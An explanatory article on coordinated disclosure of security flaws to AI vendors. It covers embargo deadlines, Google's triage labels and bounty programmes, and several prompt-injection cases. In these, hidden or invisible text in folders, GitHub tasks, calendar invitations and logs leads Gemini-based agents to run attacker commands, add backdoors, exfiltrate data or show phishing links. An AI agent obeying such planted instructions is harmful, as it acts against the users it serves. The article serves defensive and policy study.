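# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI vendors and the delay before publication

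## What it means to report a flaw and wait before publishing

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the company that can fix it, known as the vendor, and publishing only after the vendor has had time to act. The embargo is the period between the report and publication, when the finder withholds the details. The practice began with ordinary software. People who look for flaws in AI products have adopted it mostly unchanged, including its deadlines, although some of its assumptions don't suit those products well.

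A case from the summer of 2025 includes most of the steps in coordinated disclosure. On 25 June Google released Gemini CLI, a program that lets developers use its Gemini model to work on their code. Two days later the security company Tracebit told Google that a malicious folder of code could make the program run hidden commands and send the user's credentials to an attacker. Google rated the report low severity that same day, then raised the rating sharply on 23 July. It released a fixed version on 25 July, ahead of the 28 July disclosure date it had agreed with Tracebit.

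Tracebit could have published on the first day, when everyone running the program was vulnerable and had no fixed version to install. It could also have never published, but that would not have kept the flaw secret, because several other people independently found at least part of it within that month (the field calls this rediscovery).

### Publish at once, coordinate, or say nothing

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw immediately, often with demonstration code. Users who follow such news learn of the danger as early as possible and, if they know how to respond, can switch off the risky feature. Attackers learn of it on the same day, before a fix is available. The vendor has to work in public and in a hurry, which is partly the purpose of publishing this way. According to *Disclosure Choices* from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has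 handled flaw reports since 1988, people who choose full disclosure want customers to be able to demand action and other researchers to be able to confirm the finding.

A finder can instead tell nobody, or tell only the vendor and never publish. Attackers then learn nothing from the finder, though they may still discover the flaw themselves. Users keep relying on a product without being able to judge its weakness, and the vendor, facing no bad press, loses its most pressing reason to hurry. It is hard to know how often this ends badly, because undisclosed flaws leave no public data. Silence is not always the finder's choice. Most bug bounty programmes, through which vendors receive flaw reports and pay for those that qualify, still let the vendor decide whether anything is published, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

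Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Users may run the flawed product for weeks or months without knowing, but the details and the fix should then reach them together. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither immediate public disclosure nor permanent secrecy socially optimal, which leaves a wide range of possible delays.

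Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, describes a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The line climbs as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it, and falls after a patch, though never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. The area under the line is the "window of exposure", and everyone in the dispute wants it small. An embargo keeps the danger low by limiting who knows about the flaw, but it may also prolong the danger if the vendor is slow. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw in the meantime and how much faster a vendor works under a deadline, both of which are hard to measure.

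### How ninety days became the custom

In the early years of networked computing, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately. After 1988 many told CERT, which verified the flaw, alerted the vendor and published once a fix existed. According to Schneier, this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. In the 1990s researchers lost patience and began posting details of flaws to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and embarrassed vendors began fixing them.

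After a year of damaging computer worms, Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that researchers had given blueprints to the people who wrote the worms by publishing details of flaws. Schneier answered that the flaws exist whether or not anyone describes them. Yet he too favoured telling the vendor first, with a firm promise to publish in a few weeks. CERT at the time allowed 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30. The two sides were closer on the vendor's head start than their language suggests, but they still disagreed about who decides when the secrecy ends.

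In a 2007 essay that called full disclosure a "damned good idea", Schneier argued that a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the company that sold the product, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough. On this view, telling the vendor privately first works only because the vendor knows that publication will follow.

The dispute resumed in 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, published a Microsoft flaw five days after reporting it. In a reply quoted by iTnews, he said he had spent those five days trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days. Google's security staff complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were using "responsible disclosure", then the usual name for coordinated disclosure, to put off fixes for years. They proposed an upper limit of 60 days for a critical flaw in widely used software.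 An addition that September explained that the limit was not a punishment, because at some point users are better off knowing enough to decide, for example, to disable a service.

Google created a team called Project Zero in 2014 to find the secret flaws that criminals and intelligence agencies exploit, according to Security Magazine. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team published anyway when Apple and Microsoft missed the deadline. After the dispute that followed, it added a 14-day grace period in February 2015 for vendors who could give a release date within those 14 days.

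Project Zero (2019) defends the deadline from its researchers' experience. For over a decade they had let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The later record is much better. Of 1,927 reports made between the start of the 14-day grace period and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the remaining 60 became public without a patch. However, these figures come from a famous team inside Google, and the team acknowledges that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from making other people's reports wait longer.

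From 2021, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule, which gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users could install it first. In the example in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details are published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day. If attackers were already using the flaw against people, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

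In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, product, report date and deadline within a week of each report. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expresses mixed feelings about the change. Project Zero thinks a product name alone gives an attacker nothing useful, but CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who hears that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it. They can both be right, since a product is much larger to search than a feature.

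The 90-day wait before publication has only ever been a convention. CERT/CC's default is still 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaw reports from researchers, allows 120. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero itself had decided in November 2026 to shorten its wait in steps.

### The stages and the dates

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into phases running from discovery to the installation of the fix. For reports to AI vendors it helps to cut it a little differently:

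1. Report. The finder sends the vendor a description, ideally with enough detail to reproduce the behaviour. Some finders attach a deadline; Project Zero states its 90 days in the first message.
2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report, which commits it to very little. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, acknowledged a report within days in April 2025 and then left repeated questions about a fix unanswered, according to Rehberger (2025), in *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*.
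3. Classification. The vendor's staff check the claim, decide whether they accept it as a security flaw, and rank it against their other work. Tracebit's report spent 26 days under its first, low rating. The corrected version came out two days after the rating went up, though engineers may have started earlier.
4. Remediation. The vendor develops and tests a change that removes the flaw or makes it harder to exploit.
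5. Draft sharing. The finder shows the vendor the write-up, the article that will describe the flaw to the public. CERT/CC has no separate phase for this, but "avoid surprise" is among its principles. Google read an early draft of Tracebit's and sent back a comment: the program offers sandboxes, which wall it off from the rest of the machine, and warns in red text anyone who runs it without one. Tracebit printed the comment and added that running without one is the default.
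6. Publication. The finder, the vendor or both release the details.
7. Follow-up. Users install the fix where they have to, other researchers test it, and the parties correct the record if a variant of the attack still works.

Four dates are enough to judge most cases: the report, the deadline, the fix and the publication.

| Case | Report | Deadline | Fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Tracebit) | 27 June 2025 | 28 July, by agreement | 25 July | 28 July |
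| Devin (Rehberger) | 6 April 2025 | 120 days, by custom | none announced | 7 August 2025 |
| Worked example (Project Zero) | day 0 | day 90 | day 47 | day 77 |

The vendor has from the report until the fix to work on the flaw, and users then have until publication to update. Gemini CLI's users had three days. When publication comes before any fix, as with Devin, the finder should have a good reason for not waiting longer. CERT/CC considers it a good reason if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the vendor has gone silent or denies that the flaw exists. It would wait if the vendor is making progress in good faith or the flaw threatens critical infrastructure. It also warns that any embargo can end early, because attackers and other finders aren't bound by the date the finder and vendor agreed on.

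### Agents, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model is a program that takes in text and replies with text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to take actions such as running code or opening web pages. Gemini CLI and Devin are agents.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file in somebody else's code. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and that material as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. A chatbot without tools may only give a strange answer, but an agent that can read private files and reach the internet may send private data to the attacker, which is called data exfiltration.

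*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) gives an idea of how common this is. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had reported flaws in Devin, published a flaw in an AI tool every day. The first fifteen days covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent Jules, among others. Every attack began with a model reading something an outsider could have written.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has barred, such as instructions for making a weapon. People often confuse it with prompt injection, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and usually notices nothing. An embargo on an indirect injection flaw therefore protects people who have no other defence. People often publish jailbreaks without first reporting them privately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in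 *FLARE-AI* that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send AI flaws, and they see this as one reason why so many jailbreaks go straight onto social media.

### Where AI products differ from ordinary software

Most consumer AI products run on the vendor's servers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) notes that providers of hosted software can often get a fix to most customers quickly. This reduces the need for a period like Project Zero's 30 days, in which users install a patch. However, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after a fix. A researcher who wants to prove later that a flaw existed therefore needs to record it before the fix. Gemini CLI is a mixed case because the program runs on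 the user's machine and has a version number, while the model runs at Google.

Outputs also vary from run to run, so the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A single failed attempt is therefore not enough for a vendor to refute a report or for a researcher to confirm a fix. Cattell and colleagues go further and argue that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes some reports statistical.

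The remedy also depends on where the weakness lies. A conventional flaw is usually a mistake in code that a programmer can correct. If the weakness is a model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a file, the vendor may need to retrain the model, change the design or narrow the product's purpose. Gemini CLI had both kinds of flaw, and Google fixed the code. The model can still follow injected instructions, but Tracebit found that when the same injection is tried on the corrected version, the malicious command is plainly visible and needs the user's approval to run.

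Sometimes it is unclear whom to tell about a flaw. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method could not fix other people's products, and there was no list of the products that used it.

All this strains the 90-day custom, which assumes that a vendor who tries can produce a fix in that time. Willison observed that an alarming number of Rehberger's findings were still open after 90 or 120 days, mostly, he thought, because fixing them would have made the tools much less useful. Project Zero's main reassurance about publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker here. It argues that its typical report describes one link in a longer chain, that an attacker needs skill and money to build the rest, and that the published flaws attackers do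 use are those that take little further work, including design flaws. Many prompt injections take little further work because they consist of ordinary sentences, which anyone who can read the write-up can adapt.

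## How vendors receive and classify reports of AI flaws

Security teams classify new reports in a process called triage. They try to reproduce the flaw, check whether someone has already reported it, and give the report a label and a rank. The label usually determines whether the finder gets paid, and whether and when an engineer starts on a fix. Google has published more than most vendors about how it labels AI reports, and researchers have publicly disputed some of those labels.

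### Reproduction and duplicates

An engineer who can't reproduce a flaw has little to pass on to the team that runs the product. With ordinary software, a careful description is usually enough to reproduce it. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that with generative AI, Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report and a clear screen recording. Closely related models respond differently to the same query. Google also retunes its models, so a flaw may disappear and come back.

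Outputs also vary from run to run, so when staff fail to reproduce a reported behaviour, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour is rare. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, a hundred attempts will show nothing 37% of the time, and an engineer needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The vendor can't dismiss a flaw this rare, because a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

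Vendors can also mistake a model's invention for a real leak, because a model can make up text that looks exactly like someone else's private data. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use Google's model, leaks prompts between users. It notes that some of a model's inventions will look identical to a security flaw. A screenshot of apparently leaked data therefore proves little. A finder who controls two accounts can get better evidence by planting a long random string in one and looking for it in the other, since a model is very unlikely to invent that string by chance.

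Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its staff must decide whether two reports describe the same one. With conventional code, they can usually point to the faulty lines. With AI models, two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and nobody can tell which from the prompts alone. Google's reward panel has some discretion to treat one report as several flaws, or to pay once for several closely related reports.

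### The labels and what follows from them

Until October 2025, Google handled most AI reports through its scheme for abuse risks. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. For example, a social app might let people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use it to build a huge database of users. Google would want to keep the feature and add a quota, whereas a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs closing.

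A report about an AI product can end up under any of these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Reward | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | A loophole in the product | Yes, if in scope | A product team gets it to fix |
| Abuse risk | A legitimate feature that people can misuse | Yes, by impact and probability | The feature usually stays, with added protections |
| Known issue | The vendor already knows of the flaw | None | It depends on what the vendor did with the earlier report |
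| Content issue | A jailbreak or a false answer in the user's own session | None | It goes to a separate feedback channel |
| Intended behaviour | The product works as the vendor designed it | None | Usually nothing |

A flaw is "in scope" if the vendor's programme accepts reports of that kind of flaw as valid. Google treated a prompt injection as in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the state of the victim's account or anything in it. Google also accepted injections that reached a tool whose response fed into decisions that directly affected victims.

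Google then set the reward by impact and probability. Impact covered the type of harm, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A flaw rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, and one rated medium on both earned $1,337. The finder of a flaw rated low on both got public credit but no money. Google warned that abuse reports may take longer than a week to assess, because its staff have to examine the existing defences and consider what would motivate an attacker.

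Being told that an issue is already known is frustrating for the finder, who normally can't see the earlier report and has to take the vendor's word that it exists. Google has a public known-issues page for its coding tool Antigravity, which lets people check before they report.

How a report is classified also affects the embargo. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google pays a reward only if the finder gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing, but doesn't otherwise try to control what researchers publish, a policy they summarise as "we buy bugs, not silence". This gives the finder a reason to wait only while they still hope to be paid. Once Google has classified the behaviour as intended or out of scope, the finder has no reward to lose and no fix to wait for.

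### Google's first year of paying for AI flaws

Google announced the first details of its rewards for reporting AI flaws in October 2023, after making voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House (Google, 2023). By December 2024, according to Brown and Jaycox, it had received more than 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports had led a product team to add a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but may not remove its cause. In March 2025, Google updated the totals to more than 150 reports and more than $55,000 (Google, 2025).

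These numbers are small for a company of Google's size, at roughly 23 mitigations in about fourteen months and about $360 per report received. According to the same March update, Google's programme for its cloud products had triaged over 400 reports since its launch and paid more than $500,000.

Brown and Jaycox say that the one-in-six rate is similar to that of Google's other programmes. If so, reports of AI flaws weren't unusually bad. But the figure doesn't separate the other five sixths into duplicates, mistakes, out-of-scope findings and real flaws that Google decided not to fix, and that last group matters most for judging how well triage works.

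Many of the out-of-scope reports concerned jailbreaks, which Google had excluded from the start. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its harm to users is hard to assess. Different jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to say who was first. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

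The first reason is a good one for a programme built around victims. The second is an administrative problem unrelated to how dangerous a jailbreak is, and a vendor can get around it by changing what it pays for. Anthropic, for instance, has run a bounty for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests. There should be far fewer of these to compare. The third reason is too broad, because it also applies to prompt injection. Nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model, yet Google pays for some injections because of what they do to the victim. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks do real harm, and they planned grants for selected researchers to study how to rate and deduplicate them.

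### The separate AI programme of October 2025

On 6 October 2025, Google moved AI reports from its abuse scheme to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google intended the change to simplify reporting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A single panel now considers each report for both abuse and security rewards and pays the higher amount.

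According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters. It also covers attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, enable server features without authorisation, or permanently disable a product. Phishing is covered only when an attacker can plant persistent web code on a Google-branded site that other users will see without a warning that a user wrote it.

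The same article reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Prompt injection is the usual way to make somebody else's AI agent change an account or leak data, so the two lists are consistent only if Google means that the panel pays for the consequence of an injection and not for the injection itself. A researcher who makes Gemini say something odd has found a content issue, which Google wants reported through the feedback buttons in its products. If the same trick makes Gemini delete the victim's files, it should qualify.

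Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the harm. Its flagship tier includes the Gemini apps, the AI features in Search and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes Jules, AI Studio and the other Workspace applications, and the third tier includes most of the remaining AI features.

| Harm | Flagship | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 |
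| Exfiltrating sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise Google's top payment to $30,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists payments of up to $5,000 for the lower-paid categories, phishing and model theft. The low maximum for model theft is surprising because Google's earlier rules said it placed a high priority on protecting its models.

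Google said at the launch that it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. Seven months earlier, it had reported $55,000. Either reports and rewards grew very fast in 2025, or the larger figure includes conventional security flaws in AI products that the earlier one left out.

The notable changes in 2026 were to related programmes. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reported in May that Google was raising its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cutting payments for Chrome, partly because AI tools had made some kinds of flaw much easier to find. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that by March Google was complaining of a surge of AI-generated reports to its open-source programme. Some contained hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others described real coding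 mistakes in parts of a program that no attacker could reach. Google began to demand stronger proof, and on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through that programme. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Those rules don't cover reports about Gemini, but triage staff face the same kind of pressure. A vendor that receives too many bad reports will ask for stronger evidence up front, which finders of AI flaws have trouble providing when the behaviour appears in only some runs.

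### What vendors put in writing

Google's rules are unusually detailed. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a title quoted from Google's abuse rules, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied what the rest of the industry tells people who find AI flaws. They took 264 companies in nine AI categories from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, and through web searches.

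Of the 264 companies in the sample, 168 had a policy document and the other 96 (36%) had no channel for reports, not even an email address. About 40% of the sample ran a paid bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies (8%) offered only a contact address.

The researchers extended a scheme from earlier work on ordinary software to sort the text of each policy into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and promised response times. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The team split the relevant passages from those companies' policies into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 units separately. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.816, so their labels were fairly reliable. The team also traced 205 changes to AI passages in older versions of the policies.

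They then counted how often the policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing the model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

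The rates here are calculated from the paper's counts, so a few differ slightly from its printed percentages. The 71% covers only the vendors that mention prompt injection, at most 14 of the 264, so it does not mean that 71% of AI vendors accept reports of it. If one more of those vendors excluded prompt injection, the rate would fall by seven points.

The order of the table is more informative than the exact percentages. Vendors nearly always accept a flaw they define by the security rule it breaks, such as one customer reading another's data, but are reluctant to accept one they define by what the model says. In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said reports could not be reproduced. Two said they could not patch the flaw, which is a troubling reason to exclude it because users are exposed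 to an unfixable flaw for longer than to a fixable one.

Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in other ways. About 65% of them committed the vendor to a response time, compared with 31% of other policies, and 67% offered some form of safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith), compared with 18%.

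Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three profiles:

- *Proactive* (46 companies). These vendors tell researchers where AI flaws belong. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and give detailed guidance. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI to their existing rules with little explanation. The last eight take AI reports only through an unpaid side channel. OpenAI was in this group, and argued that "Model security issues are not well suited for bug bounty programs".
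- *Silent* (115 companies). They accept reports of flaws but have written nothing about AI.
- *Restrictive* (103 companies). This group consists of the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

Silent vendors are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. The coding tool Cursor counts as silent, yet its maker has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that silent vendors may accept AI flaws under their general terms, and that they could not see private programmes or internal testing. Their data also end in August 2025, before Google's new programme began.

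Written policies are also limited as evidence because they don't show how many reports a vendor rejects, how long triage takes, or whether two staff members would give the same report the same label. Finding this out requires following individual reports, and the ones that become public are mostly those that went badly. Public reports are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often triage fails, but they do show how vendors apply the labels in difficult cases.

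### Invisible text, accepted in 2024 and dismissed in 2025

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that these characters often don't show on screen, but language models often read them as ordinary text. An attacker can therefore use them in an email or web page to write a message that the model reads and the user doesn't see.

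According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google received a report on 22 February 2024 that its Gemini models could follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Models at the time were not very good at reading the characters, but Gemini 2.5, released in early 2025, often followed the hidden instructions.

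On 26 May 2025 Google received a second report, about its coding agent, Jules. Rehberger had hidden instructions in a harmless-looking task on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Jules drew up a plan, which went ahead without anyone's approval, then added a backdoor to the code and ran it. A user who opened the plan's detailed steps could have seen the extra work, but not the hidden text that caused it. When Rehberger published in mid-August 2025, almost 18 months after the first report, he found no sign that Google had mitigated the weakness.

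A month later the security company FireTail reported what looks like the same weakness in another Google product. FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation whose visible title was "Meeting". When Gemini read the event aloud to its user, it added that the meeting was optional. The researcher also replaced the organiser's name and the meeting link that Gemini gave the user, who didn't have to accept the invitation first. According to Cyber Security News, FireTail reported the flaw on 18 September 2025 and published after Google replied that it would take no action.

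According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google reasoned that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that acting on it would not make users any safer from deception.

Google's reply has some merit. In FireTail's demonstration, Gemini altered nothing in the victim's account. The attacker gained nothing until the victim believed the false organiser or followed the link, and anyone can write a lie in the visible part of an invitation, where a filter for hidden characters wouldn't stop it. The reply also fits Google's rules at the time, which required an injection to be both invisible to the victim and able to change the state of the account. FireTail had shown only the first. It might have argued under the other clause, which covered tools whose responses feed into decisions that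 affect victims, but that clause is vague.

The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because ordinary social engineering gives the victim something to suspect, such as a strange address or an odd request. Here the invitation on the screen looks normal, and the lie comes from the user's own assistant. Google's reward rules treat the chance that the victim will notice an attack as part of its probability, so under those rules this attack's invisibility should have made it more serious than a plainly worded lie.

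The word "only" is also wrong for Jules, where hidden characters led the agent to write and run an attacker's code. The attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to do anything except start Jules on the task. Although FireTail's report was about the calendar and not Jules, the cause is how Gemini models read text, and Google had accepted a report of that cause 19 months earlier. If Google's staff judge each report by what the finder managed to do in one product, they may never assess what the weakness can do across all of them.

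A mitigation may also have been feasible. FireTail tested other chatbots and found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek, like Gemini, did not. Stripping them would not solve prompt injection in general, but it would prevent attackers from hiding instructions this way.

Google's dismissal is defensible as a ruling on whether FireTail had earned a reward, but it is a poor reason to leave the weakness in place. Google used a single label to decide both questions. The earlier acceptance did little for users either, because as far as outsiders could see, the "valid" label only got the report to a product team. The October 2025 rules would probably still treat the two cases differently, since an attack that makes Jules change a victim's code looks like a $15,000 report, while an invitation that makes Gemini misname the organiser looks like a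 content issue.

### Praised, then refused

Vendors also change a report's label after first accepting it, as a 2026 case shows. The case involves Google's cloud business rather than an AI product, but the labels are the same. *ConfigConfusion* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a flaw in Config Connector, a tool for creating Google Cloud resources from inside Kubernetes, which is a system for running software across many machines. By O'Leary's account, a person with access to one small area of a Kubernetes system could get the tool to use its own, much greater permissions on their behalf and become owner of the whole organisation's cloud. He rated the flaw's severity 10.0 out of 10.

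Google gave O'Leary's report its highest priority and severity ratings, and an engineer replied, "Nice catch!" The company later told O'Leary, and then the press, that there was no vulnerability. According to Slashdot's *Google Told Researcher 'Nice Catch!' Then Denied Bug Bounty*, Google described the behaviour as "working as intended". The Register's *"Nice catch" then denied bug bounty for flaw it still hasn't fixed* reports that O'Leary therefore got neither a fix nor a reward, although Google's tracker still listed his report as accepted and high-priority.

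The security company Varonis examined the attack again that August. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Varonis, 2026) confirms that the attack works when Config Connector has broad permissions over the customer's cloud. The disagreement is about those permissions. If the customer chose to grant them, Google can argue that the tool did what its owner allowed. O'Leary can reply that the owner meant to trust the tool, not everyone who can send it a request. The same question arises whenever an AI agent acts for a user on text that a stranger wrote. Google's first answer to a 2025 report about Gemini API keys was also that the behaviour was intended.

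O'Leary published on 18 June 2026, while the flaw was still unpatched. A deadline would have made no difference by then, because Google had said there was nothing to fix.

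## What the vendor does during the wait, and what counts as a fix

When a vendor accepts a report about ordinary software, its engineers usually look for a root-cause fix, which removes the cause of the flaw so that variants of the attack fail too. Prompt injection is harder to fix this way because its cause lies in how language models read text. In the cases researchers have published, Google mostly changed the software around the model instead, for example by removing links from its answers or asking the user to approve risky actions. Whether such a change counts as a fix depends on how many other attacks it stops, which outsiders often can't find out.

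### "Invitation Is All You Need"

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such a wait. On 22 February 2025 the three researchers, from two Israeli universities and the security company SafeBreach, sent Google a detailed report with videos of attacks on its Gemini assistants. They also asked a few Google employees to alert the right people to it. Google asked them to delay publication for 90 days so that it could "identify, develop, and deploy mitigations". They agreed, and on 6 March they met Google's staff online.

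All the attacks were indirect prompt injections. The attacker sends the victim an email, calendar invitation or shared document with instructions in its title. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini something ordinary, such as what meetings are coming up. Gemini then reads the title and may follow the instructions, using whatever access the victim has given it. The attacker needs only the victim's email address.

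The researchers set out 14 scenarios and ran their experiments only on their own accounts. Some scenarios had physical effects, such as Gemini opening a window or switching on a boiler. Not every scenario was new, and on the study's website Nassi, Cohen and Yair credit Johann Rehberger with planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory before they did. They present the worm, a message that would spread itself to the victim's contacts, as something attackers could build on top of the email theft.

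The researchers rated the risks using a method adapted from the car industry's cybersecurity standard. A scenario's impact is its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. A grid then combines the two into a single rating.

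| Scenarios | Rating when reported | Rating with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing calendar details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive output, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
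| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were rated high or worse. The paper reports 73%, which would fit if it counted the video attack twice, since that attack was demonstrated through both an invitation and an email.

The last column estimates the risk under defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed themselves, not under Google's fix. These defences include keeping each tool's data away from the other tools, and comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside text. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful processors, expert knowledge of AI, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. On those assumptions the six scores average 1.17, and averages from 0.6 up to 1.2 count as "unlikely". One more point on any one score would have made the attacks "moderately likely" and moved all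 six medium risks back up to high.

Google's measures only partly overlapped with the proposed ones. According to a statement reprinted in the paper, Google made Gemini ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as those controlling a device or involving another app. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions. Google was already working on some of this and says that the researchers' report made it move faster. Its staff then reran the researchers' prompts, with many variations, to check that the defences held.

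Neither the statement nor the paper gives the date on which each defence went live. The 90 days Google had asked for ended on 23 May. By 26 June, when Google asked the researchers to include its response in their paper, it was describing the defences as deployed. The researchers presented their work at the DEF CON security conference in August, more than two months after the 90 days ended.

### How long other fixes took

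In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google about a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers understand their systems, partly by summarising logs, the automatic records of requests to a service. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that an outsider could send a request containing instructions, which would be recorded in the log. When the customer later asked Gemini about the log, its summary could include a convincing phishing link. Google announced the fix after 76 days, and Tenable published on day 90.

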